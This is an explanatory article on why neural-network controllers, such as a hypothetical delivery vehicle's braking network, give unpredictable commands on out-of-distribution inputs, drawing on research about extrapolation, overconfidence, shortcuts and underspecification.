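# Neural networks on out-of-distribution inputs: unpredictable commands and the difficulty of classifying their risk

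## A trained controller and the inputs it was not trained on

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Engineers collect examples of inputs and the outputs they want, and a computer adjusts the weights until the function roughly reproduces those outputs. Cars, drones, warehouse robots and weapons now contain such networks, and in some of these machines the output goes more or less directly to a motor or a brake. A network used this way is called a *learned controller*, or *policy*. It maps what the machine senses to what the machine does, and its output is called a *command*.

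A controller's training examples cover a limited range of situations. An input from a situation they barely cover, or do not cover at all, is *out-of-distribution* (OOD). An ordinary network has no built-in way to reject such an input. It performs its usual calculations and issues a command that its designers often could not have predicted. Safety engineers sort dangerous machines into risk classes by how badly and how often they can fail, and a machine that issues unpredictable commands is hard to classify this way.

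### A delivery vehicle and its training

Suppose a small delivery vehicle in a European city has a camera that takes ten images a second. A network turns each image into a number between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking), and the vehicle brakes by that amount. At 36 km/h, the vehicle travels one metre between images.

The imaginary vehicle's design has a real counterpart. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes a network at the chip company NVIDIA, with only about 250,000 weights, that turned front-camera images into steering commands. By March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of human driving, mostly in central New Jersey, and had paired images from the video with the driver's steering at the same moment. On a typical test drive the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

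Training the braking network works the same way. The company records human drivers and obtains N pairs, each with an image x and the braking command y that the driver gave. At ten images a second, 72 hours yield about 2.6 million pairs. Training then looks for weights that make the mean squared error small:

(1/N) · Σ (f(x) − y)²

Here f(x) is the network's command for image x. The back-propagation algorithm calculates which direction to change each weight slightly to reduce the error, and the computer repeatedly makes these changes. No step involves a definition of a pedestrian or a stopping distance. The sum includes only recorded images, so the procedure constrains the command for any other image indirectly at best.

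The *training distribution* is the range and relative frequency of situations from which the training examples come. If the company recorded on the dry and wet streets of its own city from April to October, nearly always by daylight, the training distribution contains many sunny junctions, a few night scenes and no snow. Engineers shape it further when they select data. Bojarski and colleagues kept only the stretches on which the driver stayed in lane, and they raised the share of curves to counter a bias towards driving straight. Because recordings of competent drivers contain few recoveries from mistakes, they also added artificially shifted and rotated images, each with a steering command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. The training distribution therefore differs from real traffic even on the first day of use.

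### What a held-out test establishes

To check the result, engineers hold out a random part of the recordings, say a tenth, and compare the network's commands on it with the drivers'. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good score as a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. That guarantee is fairly narrow, because the held-out images show the same streets through the same camera in the same summer. If every parked lorry in the recordings happens to be white, the held-out lorries are white too, and a network that brakes for large white rectangles scores as well as one that brakes for lorries.

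D'Amour and colleagues tested whether networks with nearly equal held-out scores also perform alike on altered inputs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, on the same images, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On held-out photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The held-out scores gave almost no indication of which copies would do better on the pixelated versions.

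The spread did not widen so much on every dataset. On a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings, accuracy dropped to 25.9%, but the copies differed only about twice as much as before. A larger network trained on far more data kept 55.5% accuracy under pixelation. Both networks date from 2020 or earlier, and the percentages would be different today. But a held-out score is still evidence about data from another source only if one assumes something about how the two sources relate. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains sets of networks that have similar held-out scores but behave differently on other data, and adds that a good score on unfamiliar data can also be an accident.

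### Defining "out-of-distribution"

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has no generally agreed precise definition, and many papers leave its meaning implicit, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. A workable definition is that an input x is OOD for a network if the situation it comes from has zero or negligible probability under that network's training distribution, or p_train(x) < ε for some small threshold ε. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for methods that detect such inputs, uses a similar definition. Its example is a photograph of a car, which is OOD relative to a collection of labelled animals because the collection contains no cars and no "car" label.

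By this definition, whether an input is OOD depends on the training distribution. A snowy street is OOD for the delivery vehicle, whose training recordings end in October, but not for a network trained on recordings from northern Norway.

Being out of distribution is also a matter of degree, and where it begins depends on the choice of ε. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate this with a set of small photographs that they brighten step by step. The classifier's accuracy is 93.7% on the originals and falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness factor rises from 1 to 4. At factor 2, the pictures plainly differ from the training data, but the network still classifies about four out of five correctly.

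The definition of an out-of-distribution input does not depend on whether the network errs on it. Guérin and colleagues separate the in-distribution domain from the set of inputs on which the network is correct, which they call the model's scope. The delivery vehicle may brake properly for a horse even though no recording contains one, and it may brake too late for a child on an ordinary sunny street. An unfamiliar input makes a wrong command more likely but not certain.

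According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work in the field uses the term more narrowly, counting an input as OOD only if its class is missing from the training labels, such as a picture of a frog given to a classifier of cats and dogs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes both this usage and a wider one that includes changes of style, context or domain. The narrow definition is of little use for a controller. The braking network outputs a number and has no classes, so its inputs have to be judged by whether the situation is new.

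### Shifts, rare cases, noise and attacks

A *distribution shift* is a difference between a network's training data and the data it receives in use. The term describes whole populations of inputs, whereas "OOD" can describe a single image. The usual types of shift come from factoring the joint probability of images x and correct commands y as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) or as p(y) · p(x | y).

In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right response to a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, if the company starts delivering in the evening, dark images become common, but a pedestrian at ten metres still calls for the same braking. In a *label shift*, the distribution of outputs, p(y), changes while p(x | y) stays the same. If the vehicle moves to a busier district, hard braking may be necessary three times as often, yet each image could have come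 from the original recordings, so no single input is OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates label shift with a class that was absent before, whereas in standard usage only the proportions of known labels change.

*Concept shift* is a change in p(y | x). If the brake pads wear down or the vehicle carries a heavier load, it must brake earlier and harder for the same image. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose ageing actuators make a learned model of its flight dangerously inaccurate. The vehicle's camera image does not show the change, so even a perfect measure of how unfamiliar the image is would not detect it.

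The training distribution does include rare cases, but training tends to produce weights that handle them poorly, because common cases dominate the average error it minimizes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that error rates climb if rare situations become common. Suppose 1% of the vehicle's recordings show night scenes, and the network brakes wrongly on 20% of those and 1% of day scenes. The overall error rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.2%. In December, when 40% of driving is after dark, the same weights produce an error rate of 8.6%. There is no sharp line between a very rare case and an OOD one. Sinha and colleagues note that a network can fail on very rare inputs even when training and use share the same distribution, because a finite sample contained too few of them.

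*Noise* is random variation that the training data already include, such as grain in a dim image or two drivers who brake differently for the same scene. More recordings of the same kind do not remove noise, whereas training on recordings of inputs similar to an OOD input makes that input in-distribution. Noise can become a covariate shift, for example if the camera mount works loose and every image blurs in a way that no recording shows.

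In an *adversarial attack*, someone deliberately alters the input to make the network fail, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. Guérin and colleagues distinguish such attacks from covariate shift by the malicious intent and the effort to keep the alteration imperceptible. Intent also affects risk estimates. An attacker, unlike bad weather, looks for the network's weakest point, so the frequency of attacks cannot be estimated from traffic statistics.

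### The permitted conditions and the model's coverage

Developers of a self-driving system declare an *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which the system is fit to operate. The delivery vehicle's ODD might be the streets of its home city at up to 40 km/h, by day or night, in dry or wet conditions, without snow or ice. Hodge and colleagues draw a diagram that separates the ODD from the situations the network can handle. The largest region, W, is everything the system could meet in the world. W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the part that the trained model covers. M has gaps of its own, labelled B. Hogde and colleagues use traffic signs as an example of these regions.

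| Region | What lies there | A traffic sign for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| W outside C | Situations beyond the ODD | A Chinese sign |
| C outside M | Permitted situations with too little training data | A toad-crossing sign that appears in three of 2.6 million images |
| B, inside M | Situations with data that training failed to turn into a correct response | A "road narrows" sign that appears in hundreds of images and has no effect on the braking |
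| M outside B | Situations that the network handles | An ordinary stop sign |

When the vehicle encounters the toad-crossing sign on a dry April morning, at 30 km/h, on a street in the home city, it satisfies every condition in its ODD, but the image is still OOD for the network. This mismatch arises because people write an ODD as a list of road types, speeds and weather, while the network's coverage depends on what appeared in front of the camera during recording. Such a list can exclude snow, but not every odd sign, fallen wardrobe or escaped pony that might turn up on a dry street.

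Hodge and colleagues count B as OOD with respect to the model, along with the uncovered part of C. This stretches the term, because the "road narrows" sign occurs often enough in the training data, and Guérin and colleagues would call the failure an in-distribution error. It is better to separate the cases because they need different fixes. The toad sign needs new recordings, the "road narrows" sign needs a change in the training procedure, and the Chinese sign needs a rule that keeps the vehicle in its home country. The diagram also oversimplifies the border of M. Engineers can write down the border of C, but nobody can draw that of M, which runs through a space with one dimension for every pixel value.

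### Familiar objects in unfamiliar scenes

The definition is hard to apply to some inputs. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes two incidents with Tesla cars. In one, a truck ahead carried a load of inactive traffic lights, and the car's display showed a stream of lights passing through the vehicle. In the other, a picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard made the car brake suddenly. Trucks, traffic lights, billboards and stop signs are all common in driving data. The detector was arguably right each time, since a traffic light on a truck is still a traffic light. Elhafsi and colleagues use the term *semantic anomalies* for such cases, in which each element is in-distribution but the combination is not.

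When they rebuilt these scenes in a driving simulator, the simulated car stopped in unsafe places such as the middle of an intersection. Hand-written rules, not a learned controller, chose that car's actions. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) collects more cases from real roads, including one in which an autonomous vehicle stopped in flowing traffic behind a truck with printed graphics that resembled stop signs.

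Whether these inputs are OOD depends on whether one considers the probability of each object or of the whole scene. The individual objects are familiar, but the scenes have almost no probability under the training distribution. For a controller, the whole scene is the right unit because the correct command depends on it. A controller should brake for a stop sign at a junction but not for one on a poster. However, the number of possible scenes grows with the number of combinations of objects, far faster than any collection of recordings. It is also not always obvious to people how to specify the anomaly. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o classed a billboard with a stop sign as normal, on the grounds that it was a useful safety reminder. That is a defensible description of the street, but it leaves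 out the danger that a controller might brake for the sign.

### Is every new image an extrapolation?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) raises a more radical objection, based on geometry. It uses a common definition, in which a new point is an interpolation if it lies inside the *convex hull* of the existing points and an extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. For the delivery vehicle, an image would count as interpolation only if some weighted average of the recorded images reproduced it exactly.

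In high dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training examples. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for N points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N stays below it. Used as a rough guide for d = 100, the formula gives about 11 trillion examples, or some 36,000 years of driving at ten images a second. Even a tiny colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. New points also rarely fall inside the hull in real image collections and in the internal representations of trained networks. Using 30 of the 512 internal dimensions of a trained ResNet-18, Balestriero and colleagues found that only 1% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

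An input can lie outside the hull and still be in-distribution, because the hull depends on one finite sample, while the definition above refers to the distribution behind the sample. For example, a held-out image from the same streets and the same summer lies outside the hull but is in-distribution. If extrapolation in this sense meant OOD, nearly every input would be OOD and the word would be useless. Guérin and colleagues come close to concluding this when they infer that only the training examples are unambiguously in-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even without any shift. Balestriero and colleagues argue that lying outside the hull is no sign of failure, since networks perform well on held-out images.

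Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric argument but disputes the choice of space. He took small networks that classify digits and simple photographs and compressed the activity of their last hidden layer, which has 128 units, into as few dimensions as possible. Eight dimensions, sometimes four, preserved the classification accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull of the training examples in that compressed space. He also found that closeness to the training examples tracked accuracy better than being inside the hull did. His networks were far simpler than a vehicle's, so the figure of eight dimensions should not be applied to vehicles. His result supports measuring familiarity by distance from known examples, which agrees with treating OOD as a matter of degree.

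### Open worlds

According to the National Academies report, recording more data cannot make the model's coverage fill the whole ODD in streets, hospitals and many other settings. The report calls these settings *open worlds*, because a system there will meet novel objects, vehicles or diseases even while it stays within its operational domain. If a new model of electric scooter appears in the city in May, the delivery vehicle's ODD then contains something that last summer's recordings lack. The National Academies therefore call for an "outer loop", in which the system detects novelties and engineers collect new data, retrain the network and adjust the rest of the controls.

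It is more reasonable to hope that training data will cover every situation in a warehouse with fixed shelves and no visitors than on a street. According to the National Academies, the data serve as the specification of a trained component, and that specification is always incomplete. Safety on the street therefore depends on the assumption that an input roughly between known examples will receive a response between the known responses. The National Academies also find that the validity of a trained component depends on its training data varying in every important way that new inputs will later vary, and that nobody can check this before deployment.

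Safety engineering has terms for describing the harm that an unfamiliar input can cause. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the delivery vehicle rolling towards a pedestrian with its brakes released, or standing still in fast traffic. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, and *likelihood* is how often it would occur; the National Academies define safety risk as a function of both. A *risk class* is the level that a framework assigns to a system or function, and it determines how much evidence or protection the system needs. The rules for assigning it differ between standards.

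## What a network computes outside its training data

The delivery vehicle's braking network returns a number for a snowy street just as it does for a dry one, because it performs the same arithmetic steps on every input. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant called a *bias*, and applies a simple function, the *activation function*, to each sum. One common activation function, *ReLU*(z) = max(0, z), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

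When a neural network computes an output, it does not compare the input with its training examples. As Rocha, Dutra and colleagues point out in *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the network performs the same operation on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, so its output looks equally fluent. That output depends on the network's architecture (the arrangement of layers and the choice of activation function) and on weights fitted to other situations during training.

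### Straight lines beyond the data

Each ReLU unit in a network either outputs zero or passes its sum on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The graph of a network with a single input is therefore a chain of straight segments, with a kink wherever a unit switches. With many inputs, the segments become flat-sided regions, and their number is finite because the number of units is finite.

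Inside the training range, more data mostly improves the position of the kinks. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with twelve ReLU units to compute x² between −3 and 3. Increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 raised the number of kinks in use only from 10 to 12, but reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052. Beyond the last kink, no data indicates that the curve should bend again, and the last segment continues indefinitely.

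Suppose a carmaker trains a very small network to estimate stopping distance from speed. On the road in question, the true distance is v²/10 metres at a speed of v metres per second, which corresponds to steady braking at 5 m/s². The training examples are 0, 10 and 20 m/s, with distances of 0, 10 and 40 metres. Two ReLU units are enough to fit all three exactly:

f(v) = v + 2 · max(0, v − 10)

| Speed (m/s) | True distance (m) | Network's output (m) | Error (m) |
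|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | +2.5 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 25 | +2.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 25 | 62.5 | 55 | −7.5 |
| 30 | 90 | 70 | −20 |
| 40 | 160 | 100 | −60 |

Between the training speeds, the network overestimates the distance by at most 2.5 metres, which is on the safe side. Above 20 m/s, it underestimates the distance by (v − 10)(v − 20)/10 metres. A held-out test at speeds up to 20 m/s would find only small, harmless errors and would not reveal that at 40 m/s (144 km/h) the car needs 60 metres more than the network estimates.

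Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output of certain ReLU networks approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction u. At distance t, the input is t·u, and a further step of length h changes the output by f((t + h)·u) − f(t·u). As t grows, this change approaches β·h, where the slope β is a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. A distance t of the order of 1/ε is enough to bring the network's slope within ε of β.

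A ReLU network has finitely many regions, so it was already clear that it must eventually become linear. The theorem shows how quickly this happens. Its proof assumes two layers, a squared-error loss and an idealised form of training in which the network is infinitely wide and the weights change in infinitely small steps. No real network meets these conditions, so experiments have to test whether the theorem applies in practice. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to their outputs just outside the training range. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in every case.

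Linear extrapolation is correct when the true relationship is linear. Xu and colleagues show that, with enough data, their idealised network learns a linear relationship everywhere if the training examples extend in all directions from the origin. In their experiments, the errors became much larger when one input had the same value in every example. A company that records only empty vans has this problem, because its data contain no information about the effect of a load.

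According to Rocha and colleagues, a network extrapolates correctly only if its architecture can represent the true relationship exactly and its training data determine which representable function is correct. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it will not continue the pattern after training on only three of them.

Engineers who know the form of the relationship can build it in. If they give the stopping-distance network v² instead of v as input, the target becomes a straight line with slope 1/10, which a ReLU network can continue beyond its training data. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that, to extrapolate, networks that process graphs need the right non-linear steps in their architecture or inputs. This works only when the relationship is known, and engineers train driving networks because nobody has a formula that turns the pixels of a street scene into the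 correct braking command.

### Other activation functions

Many current networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as the *GELU*, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The GELU is nearly zero for large negative z and nearly equal to z for large positive z. One might therefore expect a GELU network to grow without limit on one side of the data and flatten out on the other.

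Rocha and colleagues found that a network's output usually grows on both sides of its training range. They trained networks with 64 units on x² between −3 and 3 and tested them outside that range. The ReLU network kept roughly the slope it had at the edge. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The GELU network had 34 units with positive input weights, which dominated on the right, and 30 with negative ones, which dominated on the left. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000, and it was similarly far off at −200.

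This result is empirical. Of 15 GELU networks of different widths, 14 had outputs that grew on both sides, and the exception had ended training with only positive input weights. Rocha and colleagues consider the result directly relevant to Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, because Transformers commonly use GELU or similar functions. That inference is weaker than the measurement because they limit the claim of unbounded growth to networks without normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, and Transformers normally contain such layers.

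Choosing an activation function that resembles the expected pattern does not reliably solve the problem either. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, tested "snake" functions such as x + sin²(ax), which other researchers had proposed for repeating signals. Networks using these functions consistently failed to continue such signals beyond the training range. In one test, a network with a single snake unit was trained on a signal generated by the same function with a = 1. Training started from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3, but only a small minority of runs reached a = 1.

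### High confidence far from the data

The output of a classifier is a set of scores, one for each class. A formula called *softmax* turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and engineers often read the largest of them as the network's confidence. For two classes with scores s₁ and s₂, the confidence in class 1 is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Confidence depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 1 gives 73.1%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

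Suppose a ReLU classifier uses radar measurements to distinguish pedestrians from posts, and for one reading it scores "post" 1 point higher than "pedestrian". A faulty amplifier then multiplies all the measurements by ten. If the gap between the scores is proportional to the size of the measurements, it grows to 10 points. The classifier's confidence that the object is a post rises from 73% to more than 99.99%, even though the fault added no information about the object.

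Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in general. When almost any input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the network's confidence in one class tends to 100%. Once α is large enough, αx stays in one of the network's outermost regions, where every score is a linear function of α, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in that region. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common method for reducing overconfidence, does not help, because the gap still grows without limit.

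The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image therefore cannot be multiplied by ever larger factors. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested images of random noise, searching for the smallest factor by which they had to multiply each image for a network to reach 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. When they forced the scaled-up images back into the permitted pixel range, at least 98.7% still produced a confidence above 95% in each of the four ordinary networks they tested.

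Unfamiliar photographs gave a less extreme result. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 94.9% on held-out images from its own collection and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. A network with no information about the right class should have about 10% confidence in each of its ten classes. The drop is useful to designers who want low confidence to serve as a warning, but it is much too small to justify taking the confidence figures literally.

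Hein and colleagues also proved that *radial basis function* networks, whose units respond only to inputs near stored points, by contrast give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. They then trained ReLU networks to give low confidence on noise. With the stronger version of this training, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers fell to 26.3%. The training had the least effect on the unfamiliar images that most resembled familiar ones, a collection of similar photographs from other classes, where confidence was still 76.4%.

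### Drift towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict these results. It reports that as images or texts become less familiar, a network's outputs often move towards one constant value. This value is close to the *optimal constant solution*, the single output that would minimise the average training error if the network ignored its input. That solution is the list of class frequencies in the training data for a classifier, and the average of the training outputs for a network trained with squared error.

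The braking network uses squared error, so the constant is the average braking command in its training data. If the recorded drivers braked at 0.5 in 8% of the images and not at all in the others, that average is 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04. If the network's output drifted all the way to this constant on very strange images, the vehicle would hardly brake, whatever was in front of it.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, with three loss functions and both Transformers and convolutional networks, a type often used for images. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could separate the two, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant.

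According to Kang and colleagues, training adapts each layer's weights to a small number of patterns that the training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input contains less of these patterns, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the network, especially in the later layers. The biases do not depend on the input, so they make up a growing share of the output as the signal shrinks. When the researchers calculated the output from the biases of the last layers alone, it nearly matched the optimal constant.

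Kang and colleagues also report exceptions to this drift towards a constant output. Digits altered by an adversarial attack produced a stronger signal than normal digits, and the outputs moved away from the constant. In another test, a network estimated people's ages from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding random bright and dark pixels raised them away from it. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. They do not claim to know in general when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

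Whether the constant is a safe output depends on the loss function. Kang and colleagues demonstrate this with a task in which a program receives +1 for naming the right one of ten classes, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained one network to predict the reward of each option. The average reward for naming any fixed class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is the best option when the network outputs the constant. The program abstained more often as the images became stranger, while an ordinary classifier, trained only to name the class, almost never abstained. The braking network resembles the ordinary classifier because its constant reflects what drivers did on average rather than what is safest when the scene is unclear.

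### When each result applies

The theorems of Xu and Hein apply to inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues studied inputs that stay within fixed bounds but look increasingly odd. According to Rocha and colleagues, each finding is correct in its own setting. Outputs typically grow along a straight line in networks that receive a few numbers and have no upper limit on their output. They typically drift to a constant in networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, and with layers or output formulas that limit the size of the numbers.

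Rocha and colleagues list normalisation layers among the reasons for the drift. But Kang and colleagues found similar trends in small networks with and without such layers, so normalisation is probably not essential. The form of the input seems to matter more. The house-number experiment also fits Kang's result fairly well. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence moved toward the constant, as the result predicts, but only a small part of the way.

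For an actual machine, it can be hard to tell which result is relevant. Suppose the braking network receives the camera image and the vehicle's speed, and its last step converts a sum s into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). If a faulty sensor reports an enormous speed, s can rise or fall linearly with that speed, and the command tends to 1 (full braking) or 0 (no braking). If the image is strange but the speed is normal, the command may instead drift towards the constant 0.04. If both happen at once, neither result is enough to predict which effect will be stronger. Rocha and colleagues add that the constant can be more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

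### Shortcuts

An input can also be unfamiliar because a coincidence in the training data no longer holds. Suppose a vehicle for mountain roads has to brake for bears, and all the bears in its training recordings stand in snow. Of 10,000 images, 900 show snow, and 800 of those also show a bear. The rule "brake if there is snow" is right on 9,900 images, or 99%, and its accuracy on held-out images from the same recordings will be about the same. A network that has learned this rule brakes constantly in a snowy village without bears and does not brake for a bear on a green meadow.

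Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that works on held-out data of the same kind as the training data but fails under other conditions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers also call this a "spurious correlation" or "Clever Hans behaviour". Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and predicted pneumonia from how common it was there.

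Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than random guessing when the positions changed. A person would have used shape, but shape, position and the number of white pixels all fit the training data equally well. The architecture influences which shortcuts are possible, since the way a convolutional network is built would have prevented it from using position in this way.

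The features a network uses depend both on how well they predict the right output and on how easily the network can extract them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls these properties *predictivity* and *availability*. For example, a large white area is probably easier to extract than the outline of a bear. In the paper's experiments, non-linear models were more biased towards shortcuts than linear ones, and adding layers increased the bias.

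Even a correlation that researchers add on purpose does not always become a shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports on classifiers whose training clips paired a target sound with a particular background. For four pairs, including birds with wind and cars with male speech, the classifiers recognised the target less well without the background. For dogs with a ticking clock, removing the background made no significant difference. Engineers who find such a correlation in their data therefore still have to test whether the network has learned it as a shortcut.

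*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition of shortcut learning that divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the right output that the core part lacks, but in use it no longer does. This definition fits the X-ray case, where knowing the hospital improved the guess when the lungs were hard to judge. It does not fit the stars and moons, where the network used position even though shape alone determined the right output.

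### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that score about equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways. The stopping-distance network shows how this arises. Add a third ReLU unit with an adjustable weight c:

f(v) = v + 2 · max(0, v − 10) + c · max(0, v − 20)

The new term is zero at 0, 10 and 20 m/s, so the network fits the three examples perfectly for every value of c. But at 40 m/s it returns 100 + 20c metres. This is the correct 160 metres if c = 3, but zero if c = −5, which would mean the car stops instantly. Changing c does not affect the training error, so training leaves c at its random starting value unless the engineers add a penalty that shrinks unnecessary weights. Above 20 m/s the function is always a straight line, and the data leave only its slope undetermined.

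D'Amour and colleagues also measured how often the 50 image classifiers described earlier disagreed with one another. The classifiers had similar accuracy on held-out photographs, and also on the collection of familiar objects in unusual settings, but they often labeled the same image differently. On held-out photographs of the object types that occur in both collections, two copies disagreed on 24.5% of the images on average. On the objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 50.9%. Copies of the larger network in the same study disagreed less, on 9.4% and 25.3% of the images, but the rate still more than doubled from the held-out photographs to the unusual settings.

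The copies also have many errors in common. Two copies agreed on 49.1% of the unusual photographs, but each was right on only about 25.9%, so they must have given the same wrong label to at least 23%. Some of the behaviour on unfamiliar inputs therefore comes from the data and the architecture and recurs in every copy, and some depends on the random seed.

D'Amour and colleagues draw a similar distinction between causes of failure. If using a misleading feature improves accuracy on the training data, every well-trained copy of the network will tend to use it. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. If several features work equally well on the training data, the copies can fail in different ways, and they found that networks trained with different random seeds can learn different shortcuts. Engineers can therefore learn something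 about the cause of a failure by retraining the network several times and checking whether the failure recurs.

A change of equipment can reveal differences between copies of a network. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set. In two of the copies, the relationship between predicted and actual disease rates was almost identical for the four familiar camera types but clearly different for the new one. The maker of the delivery vehicle could face the same problem after switching to a new camera supplier, even if the network's test results with the old camera were excellent.

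### What designers can predict

If the last layer limits the braking command to between 0 and 1, the command will stay in that range on any image, including pure noise. This guarantee is of limited use because the range includes both no braking and full braking, and either can be dangerous.

For a ReLU network with a few numerical inputs, designers can also work out the behaviour far from the data. They can calculate the outermost slopes from the trained weights and compare them with a physical law. In the stopping-distance example, this check would reveal the missing 60 metres before the car reached 40 m/s. The check is impractical for a camera network because there are an enormous number of regions and directions, and few correspond to anything that could happen on a street.

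The optimal constant is easy to calculate because, for a network trained with squared error, it is the average of the recorded commands. It tells designers which command the network will tend to give when an image contains little that it recognises, but they cannot count on this for any single image. They can also predict the effect of a suspected shortcut, for example by editing the snow out of a bear picture and checking whether the command changes. They are unlikely to run this test for a coincidence nobody has noticed.

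The exact command a network will give in a particular unfamiliar scene is the hardest thing to predict. A trained network is usually deterministic, so engineers can find its command for any image by running it, but they need the image beforehand. The command may differ after the next round of training even if every test score stays the same. A controller's errors can also build up over time, because each command affects what the camera records next.

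## How unfamiliar inputs turn into unpredictable commands

The designers of the delivery vehicle cannot say how hard it will brake for a pony on a wet street at dusk until they run the network on an image of that scene. A command is *unpredictable* if the designers could not have stated it in advance from the design and the test results.

A command can be unpredictable without being random. The braking network is deterministic, so its command for the pony is fixed, but nobody can give odds for what it will be because there are no comparable cases to count. A fair die is random, but it is easier for a safety engineer to work with because anyone can calculate that 600 throws will show about 100 sixes.

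### Ignorance, sensitivity and noise

Often the designers simply do not know which input will arrive. This ignorance concerns the street more than the network.

Having a similar image in the training data may not help, because a network can produce very different commands for two photographs that look the same to a person. If the braking command is again 1/(1 + e^−s), it is 0.10 (light braking) for s = −2.2 and 0.90 (nearly full braking) for s = 2.2. If slightly different light changes 10,000 pixels, and each change raises s by only 0.00044, s rises by 4.4, which is enough to move the command from 0.10 to 0.90.

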